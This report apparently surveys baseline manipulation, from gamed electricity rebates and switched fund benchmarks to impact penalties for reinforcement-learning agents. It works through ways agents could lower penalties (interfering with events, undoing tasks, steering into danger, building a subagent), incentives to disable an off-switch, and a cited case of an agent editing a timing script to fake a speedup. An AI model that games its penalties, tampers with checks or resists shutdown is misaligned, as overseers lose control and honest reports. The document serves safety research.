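# Rules Measured Against a Baseline That the Optimizer Can Move

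## Rules measured against a movable baseline, and four ways to move one

Many rules judge behaviour by comparison. A government may pay a factory for emitting less than it did last year. A power company may pay customers for using less electricity than usual. The designer of an artificial agent may deduct points whenever the agent leaves its surroundings different from how they would otherwise have been. Every such rule compares the actor with a *baseline*, or reference point, which may be a state, a quantity or a behaviour.

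The comparison works as long as the actor can improve its result only by changing the behaviour in question. If the actor can also influence the baseline, the factory can emit more this year so that next year's ordinary output counts as a reduction. *Baseline manipulation* means changing the baseline to lower a penalty or raise a payment, without the change in behaviour that the rule is meant to produce. The actor is an *optimizer*, meaning anything that selects its actions according to how well they score, whether it is a person, a company or a piece of software.

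Baselines are hard to do without because the quantity of interest is often a difference from something nobody can observe. *Design of Electricity Demand-Response Programs* studies a typical case, schemes that pay households to cut their electricity use during heat waves. The utility can meter what a customer consumes but not what the customer would have consumed without the payment, so it subtracts the metered figure from a stand-in, usually the customer's past average, which the customer's own behaviour produced.

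### The penalty formula

The problem takes its most exact form in research on artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a method by which software learns from a numerical score, an *agent* acts in an environment step by step. The *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as where a robot stands and which vases are whole. The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines the *return* as the sum of all the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return.

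One further action matters here, the "do nothing" action or *no-op*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Their problem is that a task reward rarely covers everything the agent ought to leave alone. A robot whose reward depends only on crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase that stands on the shortest path. The designer could try to list every possible breakage. The alternative is an *impact penalty*, a deduction that grows with the agent's deviation from a baseline:

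total reward = task reward − β × d(state, baseline)

The *deviation measure* d is a formula for how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and β is a weight that the designer sets. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the weight with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. The robot can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes a little longer. A suitable β makes the penalty for breaking the vase larger than the value of the time saved, and the penalty for breaking the eggs smaller than the reward for the omelette.

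Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the baseline as a function, b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t), which can depend on the starting state, the previous state and the time. The agent's earlier actions helped produce the previous state, so they also influence any baseline that depends on it. Marklund and colleagues instead use as their reference value the return that results if nobody deploys the agent. Someone still has to estimate that return, but nothing a deployed agent does can change its true value.

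### A household that wastes electricity for money

Electricity rebates have the same structure, with a payment in place of a penalty. In an invented example, a household pays 0.20 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). On "event days", when power is short, the utility pays the household 1.00 for each kWh its use falls below its average over the last ten ordinary days.

On one ordinary day the household leaves a heater running in an empty garage and wastes one kWh, which costs 0.20. The waste also raises the ten-day average by 0.1 kWh, so on each event day while the wasteful day stays in the average, the household collects an extra 0.10 for a reduction it never made. It loses money if there is one such event, breaks even with two, and profits with three.

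If the utility instead averages the three highest of the ten days, and the wasteful day is among them, the wasted kWh raises the baseline by a third of a kWh, and a single event is enough.

| Event days while the waste still counts | Net gain, mean of all ten days | Net gain, mean of the three highest days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | +0.13 |
| 2 | 0.00 | +0.47 |
| 3 | +0.10 | +0.80 |

Under the second formula, an extra kWh on a day of low use does not change the baseline unless it moves that day into the top three, so the household does best to run the heater on days when its use is already high.

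The arithmetic generalises. Moving a baseline pays when

effect on the baseline × what rides on the baseline > cost of moving it

The amount that depends on the baseline is the payment per unit multiplied by the number of times the rule applies the baseline before the change wears off. For the household with the ten-day mean, this amount is 0.1 × 1.00 × the number of events, compared with 0.20.

Small changes to a formula can shift any of these terms. *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (2017) analyses a Californian method that scales the baseline by the customer's use in the couple of hours before the event. In its example, one extra unit used in those hours raises the baseline by a whole unit, whereas the ten-day mean would rise by only a tenth of a unit. The customer gains the rebate and pays only the retail price for the extra unit. The method caps the adjustment at 20 percent,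 and customers in the model inflate their use by the full 20 percent. *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019) considers customers who state their own baseline. Without a penalty, they do best by reporting a very high one. With a penalty, the utility can limit the inflation by calling on each customer rarely.

A real customer does not know how many events are coming. Wang and Tang (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs*, model a customer who weighs each day's use against uncertain future rebates, under baseline formulas that average the highest X of the last Y ordinary days. Using an extra kWh on an ordinary day never lowers the baseline or a future rebate and may raise both, so it can be worth more to the customer than its immediate use. Wang and Tang prove that the customer's best plan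 is to consume at least as much on ordinary days as without the programme, and at most as much on event days. The theorem does not give the size of the distortion, which depends on prices, the formula and how likely events are. They also cite a report of customers who lit a stadium in the daytime to raise their chance of large rebates.

### Four routes

The fields concerned have no shared vocabulary for such moves, and the four routes below are this report's own division. One scheme can involve several routes.

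An optimizer can *inflate the record* before anyone reads it, as the household does. This requires a rule that sets the baseline from past data and an optimizer that knows, at least roughly, how the formula works. Conversely, a worker whose next target depends on current output can limit that output now, which economists call the *ratchet effect*.

Some baselines are predictions about a counterfactual, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An optimizer can move such a baseline by *changing what the counterfactual would contain*. An impact penalty counts only the difference between the actual state and the baseline, so harm that appears in both adds nothing to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing, so a crash hardly deviates from a do-nothing baseline. The danger in their example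 is part of the task, but an agent that could make its own inactivity harmful could reduce its penalty for later harm.

Where the rule compares the optimizer with something else, such as a stock index or a rival program, the optimizer may be able to *choose or alter the comparator*. American mutual funds show their returns beside those of a benchmark index that they pick themselves. Mullally and Rossi (2025), in *Moving the Goalposts?*, collected these choices by hand from the funds' prospectuses and found that funds add indexes with lower past returns and drop indexes with higher ones. This makes a fund's past results look better without changing what it earned. Funds with high fees, poor performance or departing investors were more likely to do it, and funds that did it then attracted new money. MFDF's *Study Analyzes Mutual Fund Benchmarks and Performance* (2022), a notice on an earlier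 version of the research, reports that 36.5 percent of the funds changed a benchmark at least once between 2006 and 2018. On average, switching made a fund's performance against its benchmark look 0.8 percent better over one year and 4.8 percent better over ten.

The baseline can also be moved in software speed tests. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) reports one piece of tuned code that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version and 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had actually improved on. Both figures are correct, but only the second measures the improvement. An agent with access to the test files can also tamper with the baseline measurement itself. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) describes an agent told to make a program run four times faster. The agent edited the timing script, cutting the number of repetitions from ten to two and adding 50 milliseconds to the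 baseline. The script then showed a speedup of 5.1 times, nearly all of it due to the edits. Thaman labels the accompanying traces as synthetic reconstructions of patterns that recurred across test runs, so the case illustrates a type of behaviour rather than recording a particular run.

*Drift* happens when a rule resets the baseline to the optimizer's latest position. Suppose a regulator allows a plant to discharge up to 5 percent more into a river than it did the year before. The plant can comply every year and still be discharging 63 percent more after ten years. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar gap in a penalty that compares the present state with the one that would exist had the agent skipped only its last action. In their example, the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase is still whole when the states are compared. By the time it falls and breaks, the baseline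 also includes the broken vase. Drift can happen unintentionally, because ordinary behaviour moves the baseline, but an optimizer can also exploit it deliberately by splitting a large change into steps small enough to pass.

### Manipulation, honest updating and the incentive to manipulate

Baselines also move for good reasons. A household that buys an electric car uses more power on ordinary days, so its average ought to rise. On the meter, this can look just like the heater in the garage. The two cases differ in whether the household would have used the power if no rebate depended on it, which the meter does not record.

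A dispute over executive pay shows how hard the distinction can be to draw from data. Companies often justify a chief executive's pay by comparing it with pay at peer companies. Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, found that firms appear to select highly paid peers, even after allowing for industry, size and the executive's responsibilities. Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2017), in *Peer choice in CEO compensation*, accept this finding but argue that highly paid peers are the right comparison for an unusually able executive. They attributed most of the effect on pay to talent and the rest to self-serving peer choice. This result depends on how well their measures capture ability, which nobody observes directly.

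A rule can sometimes avoid the question of motive. Mullally and Rossi (2022) propose in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance* that funds compare past returns only with the indexes they cited when they earned those returns. A fund with a new strategy could still adopt a new index for future returns, but the change would not make its past returns look better.

Having a reason to move a baseline is also different from being able to move it. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) ask whether control over a variable would be useful to the agent and whether the agent can control it. The household would profit from a higher rebate rate but cannot set one. It can repaint the garage, but that would not change its bill. They draw the situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and prove that for a single decision an incentive to control a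 variable is possible only if a path runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. For the household, the path runs from the wasted kWh through the ten-day average to the rebate. An *external baseline*, one that depends only on things the optimizer cannot affect, removes the arrow from the wasted kWh to the baseline, while a flat payment that ignores the average removes the arrow from the average to the rebate.

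The path test shows whether the agent's choice would matter if it acted through that one variable alone, without accounting for costs. With a single event, the household has an incentive in this sense, worth 0.10, but would lose money by acting on it. Everitt and colleagues note that their criteria cannot compare the strength of different incentives, so costs have to be compared after the path test.

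An agent with no incentive to move a baseline may still move it by accident. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) distinguishes things that are open to deliberate manipulation from things that side effects easily disturb. For example, a computer system that makes users type out a full command before it deletes their files prevents accidents but does not stop an intruder. The paper proposes a training objective that gives an agent no credit for results it achieves through a protected part of the environment. If that part were a baseline, the agent would have no reason to manipulate it but could still shift it while doing something else.

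### What each kind of evidence can establish

A formal argument can show that, under stated assumptions, a rule rewards manipulation by an optimizer that finds the best policy. It doesn't show whether an actual agent, person or company will find that policy. An incentive also doesn't prove intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while an incentive concerns only whether the best policies would benefit from control.

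Experiments can show whether trained agents will exploit an opening, but the rates they produce generalise poorly across settings. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents took planted shortcuts in 57.1 percent of runs on artificial data-analysis tasks, often after recognising the shortcut as invalid. Thaman tested 13 mostly older models on different tasks and found rates between 0 and 13.9 percent. Both benchmarks count many kinds of cheating, and tampering with a baseline is only one of them.

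In experiments with human subjects, a researcher can change only the rule and so attribute a change in behaviour to it, but the stakes are usually small and the sessions short. Production and market records cover real money over many years, but the analyst has to estimate what would have happened otherwise and infer motives from choices, as in the argument over executive pay. Policy documents record the baseline that officials chose and the safeguards they attached to it, but evidence of how companies respond has to come from other records.

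## What each choice of baseline rewards in an impact penalty

An impact penalty has two parts that a designer can choose separately, the baseline and the deviation measure. Krakovna and colleagues separated them to trace each bad incentive to its source. In their analysis, the baseline determines whether an agent gains by blocking events it did not cause, or by undoing its own work. The deviation measure determines whether a large accident brings a larger penalty than a small one.

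### Two deviation measures

The simplest measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = highest expected value of γᴺ over all policies

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor no greater than 1. If γ is 1 and nothing happens by chance, R is 1 when the agent can get to y at all and 0 when it cannot. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90. Subtracting R(current state; baseline) from 1 gives a penalty, but it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase can break another ninety-nine at no extra cost.

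*Relative reachability* corrects this by averaging over all possible states s:

d = average over s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current state; s), 0)

With γ at 1, this is the share of all states that are reachable from the baseline but not from the agent's current state. Suppose a room holds two vases, so it has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the baseline is "both whole", all four states are reachable from it. After breaking the first vase, the agent can reach only two, so the deviation is 1/2. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 3/4. The deviation also depends on the baseline. If the agent has broken only the first vase and the baseline is a world with only the second broken, the deviation is 1/4.

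Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility*, which replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most reward the agent could collect from state s if r were its goal. In the notation that Krakovna and colleagues use,

d = average over r of |V_r(baseline) − V_r(current state)|

The penalty measures the change in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals. The rationale is that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later, and the correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the right goal requires. Nobody knows the right goal in advance, but preserving the agent's ability to pursue many goals tends to preserve its ability to pursue the right one. For example, breaking a vase makes every goal that involves the vase harder to achieve.

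Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while attainable utility also penalizes gains. Turner and colleagues defend penalizing gains with the example of a factory robot that expects someone to switch it off. If the robot hides, it keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, which counts as a gain, so a measure that counts only losses does not penalize hiding. However, counting gains also penalizes the agent for improvements that its designers would welcome.

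Some failures come from the measure alone. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste, measured against an idle plant. It will choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the baseline would not help, because the formula treats all waste alike.

### Starting state: a reason to interfere

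The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began. It works well where the agent is the only source of change. Where there are other sources, the penalty also grows with changes the agent did not cause, even the movement of a clock's hands, as Turner and colleagues point out. The agent can then keep its penalty down by preventing those changes, which is called *interference*.

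In the standard example, from Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt.

Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, although it could have done so from the starting state, so the relative reachability penalty rises. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt instead, those states stay reachable. Both routes earn the same reward of 50 in the same time, so they differ only in the penalty. An agent that finds the best policy will therefore take the customer's meal away, however small the penalty weight β is.

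The baseline produces this incentive only when the measure gives the two routes different penalties. Under the cruder measure, 1 minus the reachability of the baseline, the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 on both routes, because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has no reason to touch the sushi.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a formal test. The test sets the task reward to zero, so the agent optimizes only the side-effect term. If some policy then scores higher than the default policy (for example, doing nothing), the agent has an incentive to interfere.

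### Inaction: a reason to undo the task

The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. It passes this test in a world without chance events, because an agent that does nothing stays exactly at the baseline and its penalty is zero. Penalties are never negative, so no other policy can score higher. The customer eats the sushi in the baseline as well, so the agent is not penalized for allowing it.

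An earlier version, by Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, uses the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, they make the switch-on depend on a signal through a wire that crosses something noisy, such as an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of interruption. If X is the event that the signal gets through, the penalty is

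R = max over w of |P(w given X) − P(w given not X)|

Here w is a coarse description of the world, made up of millions or billions of varied quantities such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of them at once.

People may react to the presence of an idle AI, so a world with one is not quite the same as a world with no AI. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore keep the AI in a sealed box, where nobody outside can see whether it is running. They also concede that if the activation signal failed, the operators would probably try again. The "no AI" baseline would then soon contain a working AI, unless the designers found a way to make the AI disregard such attempts.

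The inaction baseline removes interference but creates a reason for *offsetting*, or undoing an effect to get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use a second conveyor belt, which carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end. In a 20-step episode, the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt. In the baseline nobody rescues the vase and it breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole.

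Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step away from the baseline. An agent that rescues the vase and keeps it safe for the remaining 18 steps scores 50 − 36 = 14. If it instead collects the 50 for the rescue and puts the vase back one step later, it scores about 48, because the vase then breaks much as it would have done anyway. A smaller penalty does not change the ranking. With a penalty of c per step, the scores are 50 − 18c and roughly 50 − c, so letting the vase break scores higher for any c above zero.

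The deviation measure also matters here. If it counts only losses and γ is 1, the agent incurs no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, because it could always put the vase back, so there is nothing to offset. But the penalty then no longer covers any effect that the agent could reverse, whether or not it ever does.

### Stepwise inaction and the need for rollouts

Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove offsetting. This baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is therefore penalized for each effect once, when it earns the reward for it. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives a penalty of 2. At the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe. Doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent receives no further penalty and nets 48. Putting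 the vase back is a new deviation, which adds another penalty of 2 and leaves the agent with 46.

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about how the world comes to suit human purposes. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people have already arranged as they want it. The inaction baseline fits a world that will come to suit them through processes already under way, if the agent leaves those processes alone. The stepwise baseline fits a world that people keep rearranging in response to what the agent does.

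A baseline that looks back only one action misses delayed harm, as when an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and it breaks some steps later. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by simulating a future in which the agent does nothing from a given state onward. The designer runs one rollout from the current state and another from the baseline state, then compares them. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

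Turner and colleagues use an off-switch example to show the difference a rollout makes. An agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within its first two steps, and its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that they use elsewhere, disabling the switch at once is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. A comparison one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of 1. With a rollout, the agent that waits keeps doing nothing and is shut down, so the penalty for disabling the switch is close to 250.

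Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one fixed later step and so miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted sum over all later steps:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × [V(now) + γ × V(one idle step later) + γ² × V(two idle steps later) + …]

Both versions need a model that predicts what happens when the agent is idle. Lindner and colleagues object to assuming that the agent is idle, because an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing in a rollout that forbids further action. Its penalty then includes a fall that it would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's own policy instead.

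### The front door and the tradeoff

Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline handles some delayed effects badly. In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent immediately receives a penalty. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door.

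Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default. Leaving the door open therefore adds no further penalty, while closing it takes an extra step. The agent walks off, having already been penalized for damage it could easily have prevented. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a house whose door was never opened, so the agent avoids the penalty by closing the door. The 2020 paper recommends the inaction baseline for this reason.

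Closing the door is also offsetting, but of a kind people want. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, a 2020 post by Victoria Krakovna (writing as Vika), attributes the difference to the task's purpose. Getting the vase off the belt was the goal of the task, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting out, and neither baseline contains this information.

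| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Front door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | Agent gains by putting the vase back (unwanted) | Agent gains by closing the door (wanted) |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | No gain from putting it back (wanted) | No gain from closing it (unwanted) |

The stepwise baseline discourages offsetting because it includes each effect as soon as the agent has been penalized for it. For the same reason, it gives the agent no incentive to prevent delayed harm it has already set in motion. Stuart Armstrong, commenting on the post, called the penalty time-inconsistent. The agent counts the broken vase as a penalty while it is indoors, but not one step later.

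Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward, so that the agent earns a small reward on every step while the vase is safe instead of a single reward of 50. In the example above, any reward of more than 2 per step outweighs the penalty, so keeping the vase is worthwhile. Where changing the reward is impractical, the designer can restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the baseline then starts from a world where the vase is safe.

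Lindner and colleagues find three faults with rewarding finished states. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to accept side effects to reach those states. Many tasks have no finished state and give reward gradually. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown. They would prefer a baseline built from a causal diagram of the task, which would protect the consequences of the goal and let the agent undo everything else. They work this out only for tasks with a definite goal state.

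*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) proposes a compromise that restarts the inaction baseline at regular intervals. Within each short window, the agent has a reason to clean up after itself, as with the door. Effects from earlier windows become part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to reverse an old change that other people may since have made plans around. The penalty still doesn't count harm that appears only after the window closes.

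### Unsafe defaults and chaotic worlds

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that a baseline should represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent is not penalized for events it did not cause. Lindner and colleagues say that it should instead represent a safe policy, because a default baseline does not penalize the agent for harm that would also happen by default. For a cleaning robot, the two baselines usually coincide, because doing nothing is usually harmless. They differ when something depends on the agent's constant attention, as when it is driving a car. The stepwise baseline is more exposed to this problem because it is calculated by supposing that the agent stops acting at each step, including in situations that the agent itself brought about.

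Lindner and colleagues' other objection concerns chaotic environments, where tiny causes have large effects. If the agent crosses a room, the weather some weeks later will differ from the weather in the baseline, so every action carries a large penalty. With a high β the agent does nothing, and with a low β it can cause real damage, because the formula does not distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. The problem is worse for a more capable agent, which can foresee more of the differences.

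The useful range of the penalty weight β can be narrow even without chaos. In Turner and colleagues' set-up, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, which ends the episode and leaves it unable to pursue anything else. Their scaling makes the penalty for losing every ability equal to β, so an agent with β above 1 never finishes its task.

Armstrong and Levinstein had anticipated the problem of chaos. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and then tips a very close election. They argue that the breakfast should not count as high impact even though it changed the result, since many other small things could have done the same. Their penalty compares probabilities rather than single histories. If nobody could have predicted which way the breakfast would tip the vote, each candidate's chances are about the same with the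 AI as without it. Lindner and colleagues endorse the idea, but in 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that used it.

### Drift

Each action the agent takes moves the stepwise baseline, but its actions cannot move the starting-state or inaction baselines, at least under these definitions. This difference matters most when a designer uses the comparison with the baseline to limit each action instead of penalizing it.

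Suppose an agent manages a reservoir, and each of its actions may raise the stored volume by at most 1 percent over what it would have been without that action. After n actions at this limit, the volume is 1.01ⁿ times the original. It doubles after about 70 actions and quadruples after about 140, even though every action complies with the rule. The same limit measured against an inaction baseline would keep the volume within 1 percent of its undisturbed level.

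A penalty that adds up over time, by contrast, can't be reduced by splitting a change into smaller steps. If the penalty is 2 for each unit of water the agent adds, going from 100 units to 200 incurs a total penalty of 200, whether it takes one step or seventy. The agent is still free to double the water.

When the baseline resets at every step, how much an agent can reduce its total penalty by splitting a change into small steps depends on the formula. If the penalty is the square of the change, adding 100 units at once incurs a penalty of 10,000, while adding them one at a time incurs 100 in total. If the designer ignores changes below some tolerance, steps smaller than that incur no penalty. Turner and colleagues' scaling allows a smaller reduction, because it divides each change by the agent's current ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. An action that doubles that ability incurs a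 penalty equal to the weight. Seventy actions that each raise it by 1 percent also double it, but their penalties total 0.70 times the weight.

A designer can make the total penalty independent of the route the agent takes. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty equal to the change in distance from the baseline at each step. Apart from discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and only the final distance remains. But this penalty also rewards the agent for moving back toward the baseline. In the vase example, with an inaction baseline, the agent would lose 2 for rescuing the vase and regain 2 by putting it back. It would finish with 50 if the vase broke and 48 if the vase stayed safe.

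The scheme in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) avoids the refund. It works like insurance for software agents, with a charge for each action that has outside consequences. The charge is the extra risk compared with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. A contract fixes the defaults in advance, so the operator cannot pick a convenient one after seeing the price. Within one insured unit, such as one company over a set period, exposure only accumulates, and the total charge depends only on its starting and ending levels. Chen proves that splitting an action into smaller ones does not change the total.

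Chen adds a running budget. The agent may act only if a cautious estimate of the charge fits within the remaining budget, and the system then subtracts that estimate. If the estimates hold, this caps total risk at the original budget rather than capping each step. The proof covers only a single insured unit, so an operator can still escape the cap by spreading actions over several companies, sessions or helper agents. Chen leaves it to the contract to define the unit broadly enough to prevent this.

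### How recent work uses these baselines

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on comparisons with inaction or a fixed default. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines the results of its actions before taking them. It adopts the stepwise baseline for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: this baseline penalizes the agent only once for each action and never for inaction. The paper rejects the starting state as a baseline because that would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause.

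Other designers use a sensible alternative action as the baseline instead of inaction. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of each action's harm rate from its outcome, measuring harm relative to a reference action that the designer specifies or takes from an existing policy. In medicine, this baseline fits the decision better than inaction would. For an early-stage patient, the question may be whether surgery does more harm than a less invasive treatment, rather than more harm than no treatment. The method still makes a new comparison at each decision, so it doesn't measure harm that builds up over a series of acceptable choices.

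*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives for an agent that should accept correction. Low impact, measured by attainable utility, comes after deference to humans, a working off-switch and truthfulness, but before the task itself. Because the agent is uncertain about the state of the world, the impact penalty compares the agent's expectations before and after it acts. "Inaction" is a symbolic option that the agent cannot choose and that by definition leaves the world exactly as it is.

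In Nayebi's one-round game, this simplification is harmless. In a world that changes by itself, it would mean comparing outcomes with the present moment, and the agent would again be penalized for the sushi the customer ate. TurnTrout, commenting on Vika's post, warned that using the present as a baseline also gives the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown takes away nearly everything it can currently do. Nayebi guards against this by ranking deference and the off-switch above the impact penalty.

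A penalty that is zero when the agent does nothing also needs to be paired with a strong enough task reward. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no outcome reward cut task success to zero in every run. It calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends using the outcome reward to get the agent to complete the task and the penalty only to steer how it does so.

Marklund and colleagues use the world without an agent as a threshold instead of a target. Performance is detrimental if the designer would have preferred that world. The agent isn't penalized for changes the designer likes, so rescuing a vase raises its score and it has no reason to put the vase back. However, the comparison depends on what the designer actually prefers, which impact penalties were meant to avoid having to specify. A robot that knocks over a vase also falls below the threshold, even though this isn't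 a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues therefore add a much lower reference value, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences, and judge how catastrophic an outcome is by how far it falls from the threshold towards that lower value.

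## How an agent can change what "doing nothing" would lead to

An impact penalty does not cover harm that would also happen by default, so it covers very little if the default is bad enough. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent driving a car along a winding road. If the agent stops acting at any point, the car crashes. The agent can spill coffee in the car without a penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

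This happens under the stepwise baseline. An inaction baseline that starts before the journey instead compares the car with one that never left the garage, where the coffee is still in its cup.

### Harm that a crash would hide

The inaction rollout, the simulated future in which the agent stays idle, hides the coffee spill. With rollouts, both versions soon end in the same wreck and differ only in the few steps before it. Without rollouts, the comparison covers only one step ahead, when the car is usually still on the road in both versions, so the spill counts in full.

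The weighted sum that Krakovna and colleagues use gives the first n steps of a rollout a combined weight of 1 − γⁿ. If γ is 0.99 and the car would crash after three steps of doing nothing, spilling the coffee incurs about 3 percent of the penalty it would incur in a parked car. Designers add rollouts to catch delayed harm, but rollouts also reduce the penalty for immediate harm when something worse is about to happen.

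Rollouts can also penalize good driving. If the deviation measure counts gains as well as losses, each turn of the wheel counts as a new deviation because it prevents the crash that doing nothing would have caused. Victoria Krakovna considers this a general flaw of rollouts. The 2018 paper suggests "following the road" as a better default than doing nothing, but acknowledges that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

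### Entering danger on purpose

An agent could try to avoid the penalty for some harm by first putting itself in a position where doing nothing is dangerous. Rollouts discourage this because the action that creates the danger already leads to a crash in the simulated future. An agent that sets a parked car moving therefore incurs most of the penalty for the crash at once. If its task requires driving, however, it incurs that penalty anyway, so creating the danger adds no extra penalty.

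An agent can still lower its total penalty by deliberately entering a state where doing nothing leads to harm, because rollouts discount the future. In an invented example, an agent would incur a penalty of 100 for destroying a lorry's cargo in the depot. The measure counts only losses, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the cargo makes up nearly all of what a crash would destroy. The agent instead sets the lorry rolling towards a bend twelve idle steps away. The rollout includes the crash at a weight of 0.9¹², so the penalty is 28. Letting the lorry coast is the same as doing nothing, so it adds no penalty. When the crash is one idle step away, the agent destroys the cargo for a penalty of 10, then steers round the bend. The total is 38 instead of 100. With γ at 0.99 the total would be about 90, so the agent gains less when γ is higher.

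Comparing the two futures at one fixed later step, as Turner and colleagues do, can remove the penalty altogether. If the comparison looks ten steps ahead and the bend is twelve steps away, the lorry is still intact at the comparison point when the agent sets off, so the crash adds no penalty. After a few steps of coasting, the wreck appears in both futures, so destroying the cargo adds no penalty either. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner said that the rollouts in the original experiments ran to the end of each episode, which lasted 15 or 20 steps. Rollouts that long would include the crash from the start.

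### The same harm at two moments

Stuart Armstrong objects that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent: the agent weighs the same outcome differently at different moments, although it has learned nothing new in between. Krakovna gives a driving version of the front-door example. An agent has to drive down a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps its speed, and if the agent then does nothing, the car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. As with the open door, the agent incurs the penalty when it sets off, and braking later does not reduce it.

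Suppose the penalty for the death is 100, the reward for arriving is 150, and the delay from stopping at the light reduces that reward by 1. The agent sets off and drives through the light. If the reward for arriving is only 50, the agent stays parked, even though it could have driven and stopped safely.

Before leaving, the agent that earns 150 would give up almost 100 for an automatic brake that stops the car at red lights, because the idle car in the rollout would then stop too. But once it reaches the light, it would not give up 1 to save the same person. An agent that adds up its penalties in advance foresees this and keeps to its plan, but the plan is still bad.

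The penalty is calculated from a rollout in which the agent is idle, so intending to brake does not lower it. The agent can lower the penalty only by changing what happens while it is idle. The automatic brake is a harmless change of this kind, but an agent could also build a machine to do its work.

### A second robot

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) develops this idea in a small grid. A robot moves one square per turn and can handle objects in the eight squares around it. Three parts beside it fit together into a second robot, the *subagent*. The task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east. A one-way door just before the button lets robots go in but not back out.

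The penalty is attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a red button. An agent n steps from the button can walk straight there for a discounted reward of V = γⁿ, which measures its ability to achieve the goal. The agent starts eight steps away, so with γ = 0.95, V starts at 0.66.

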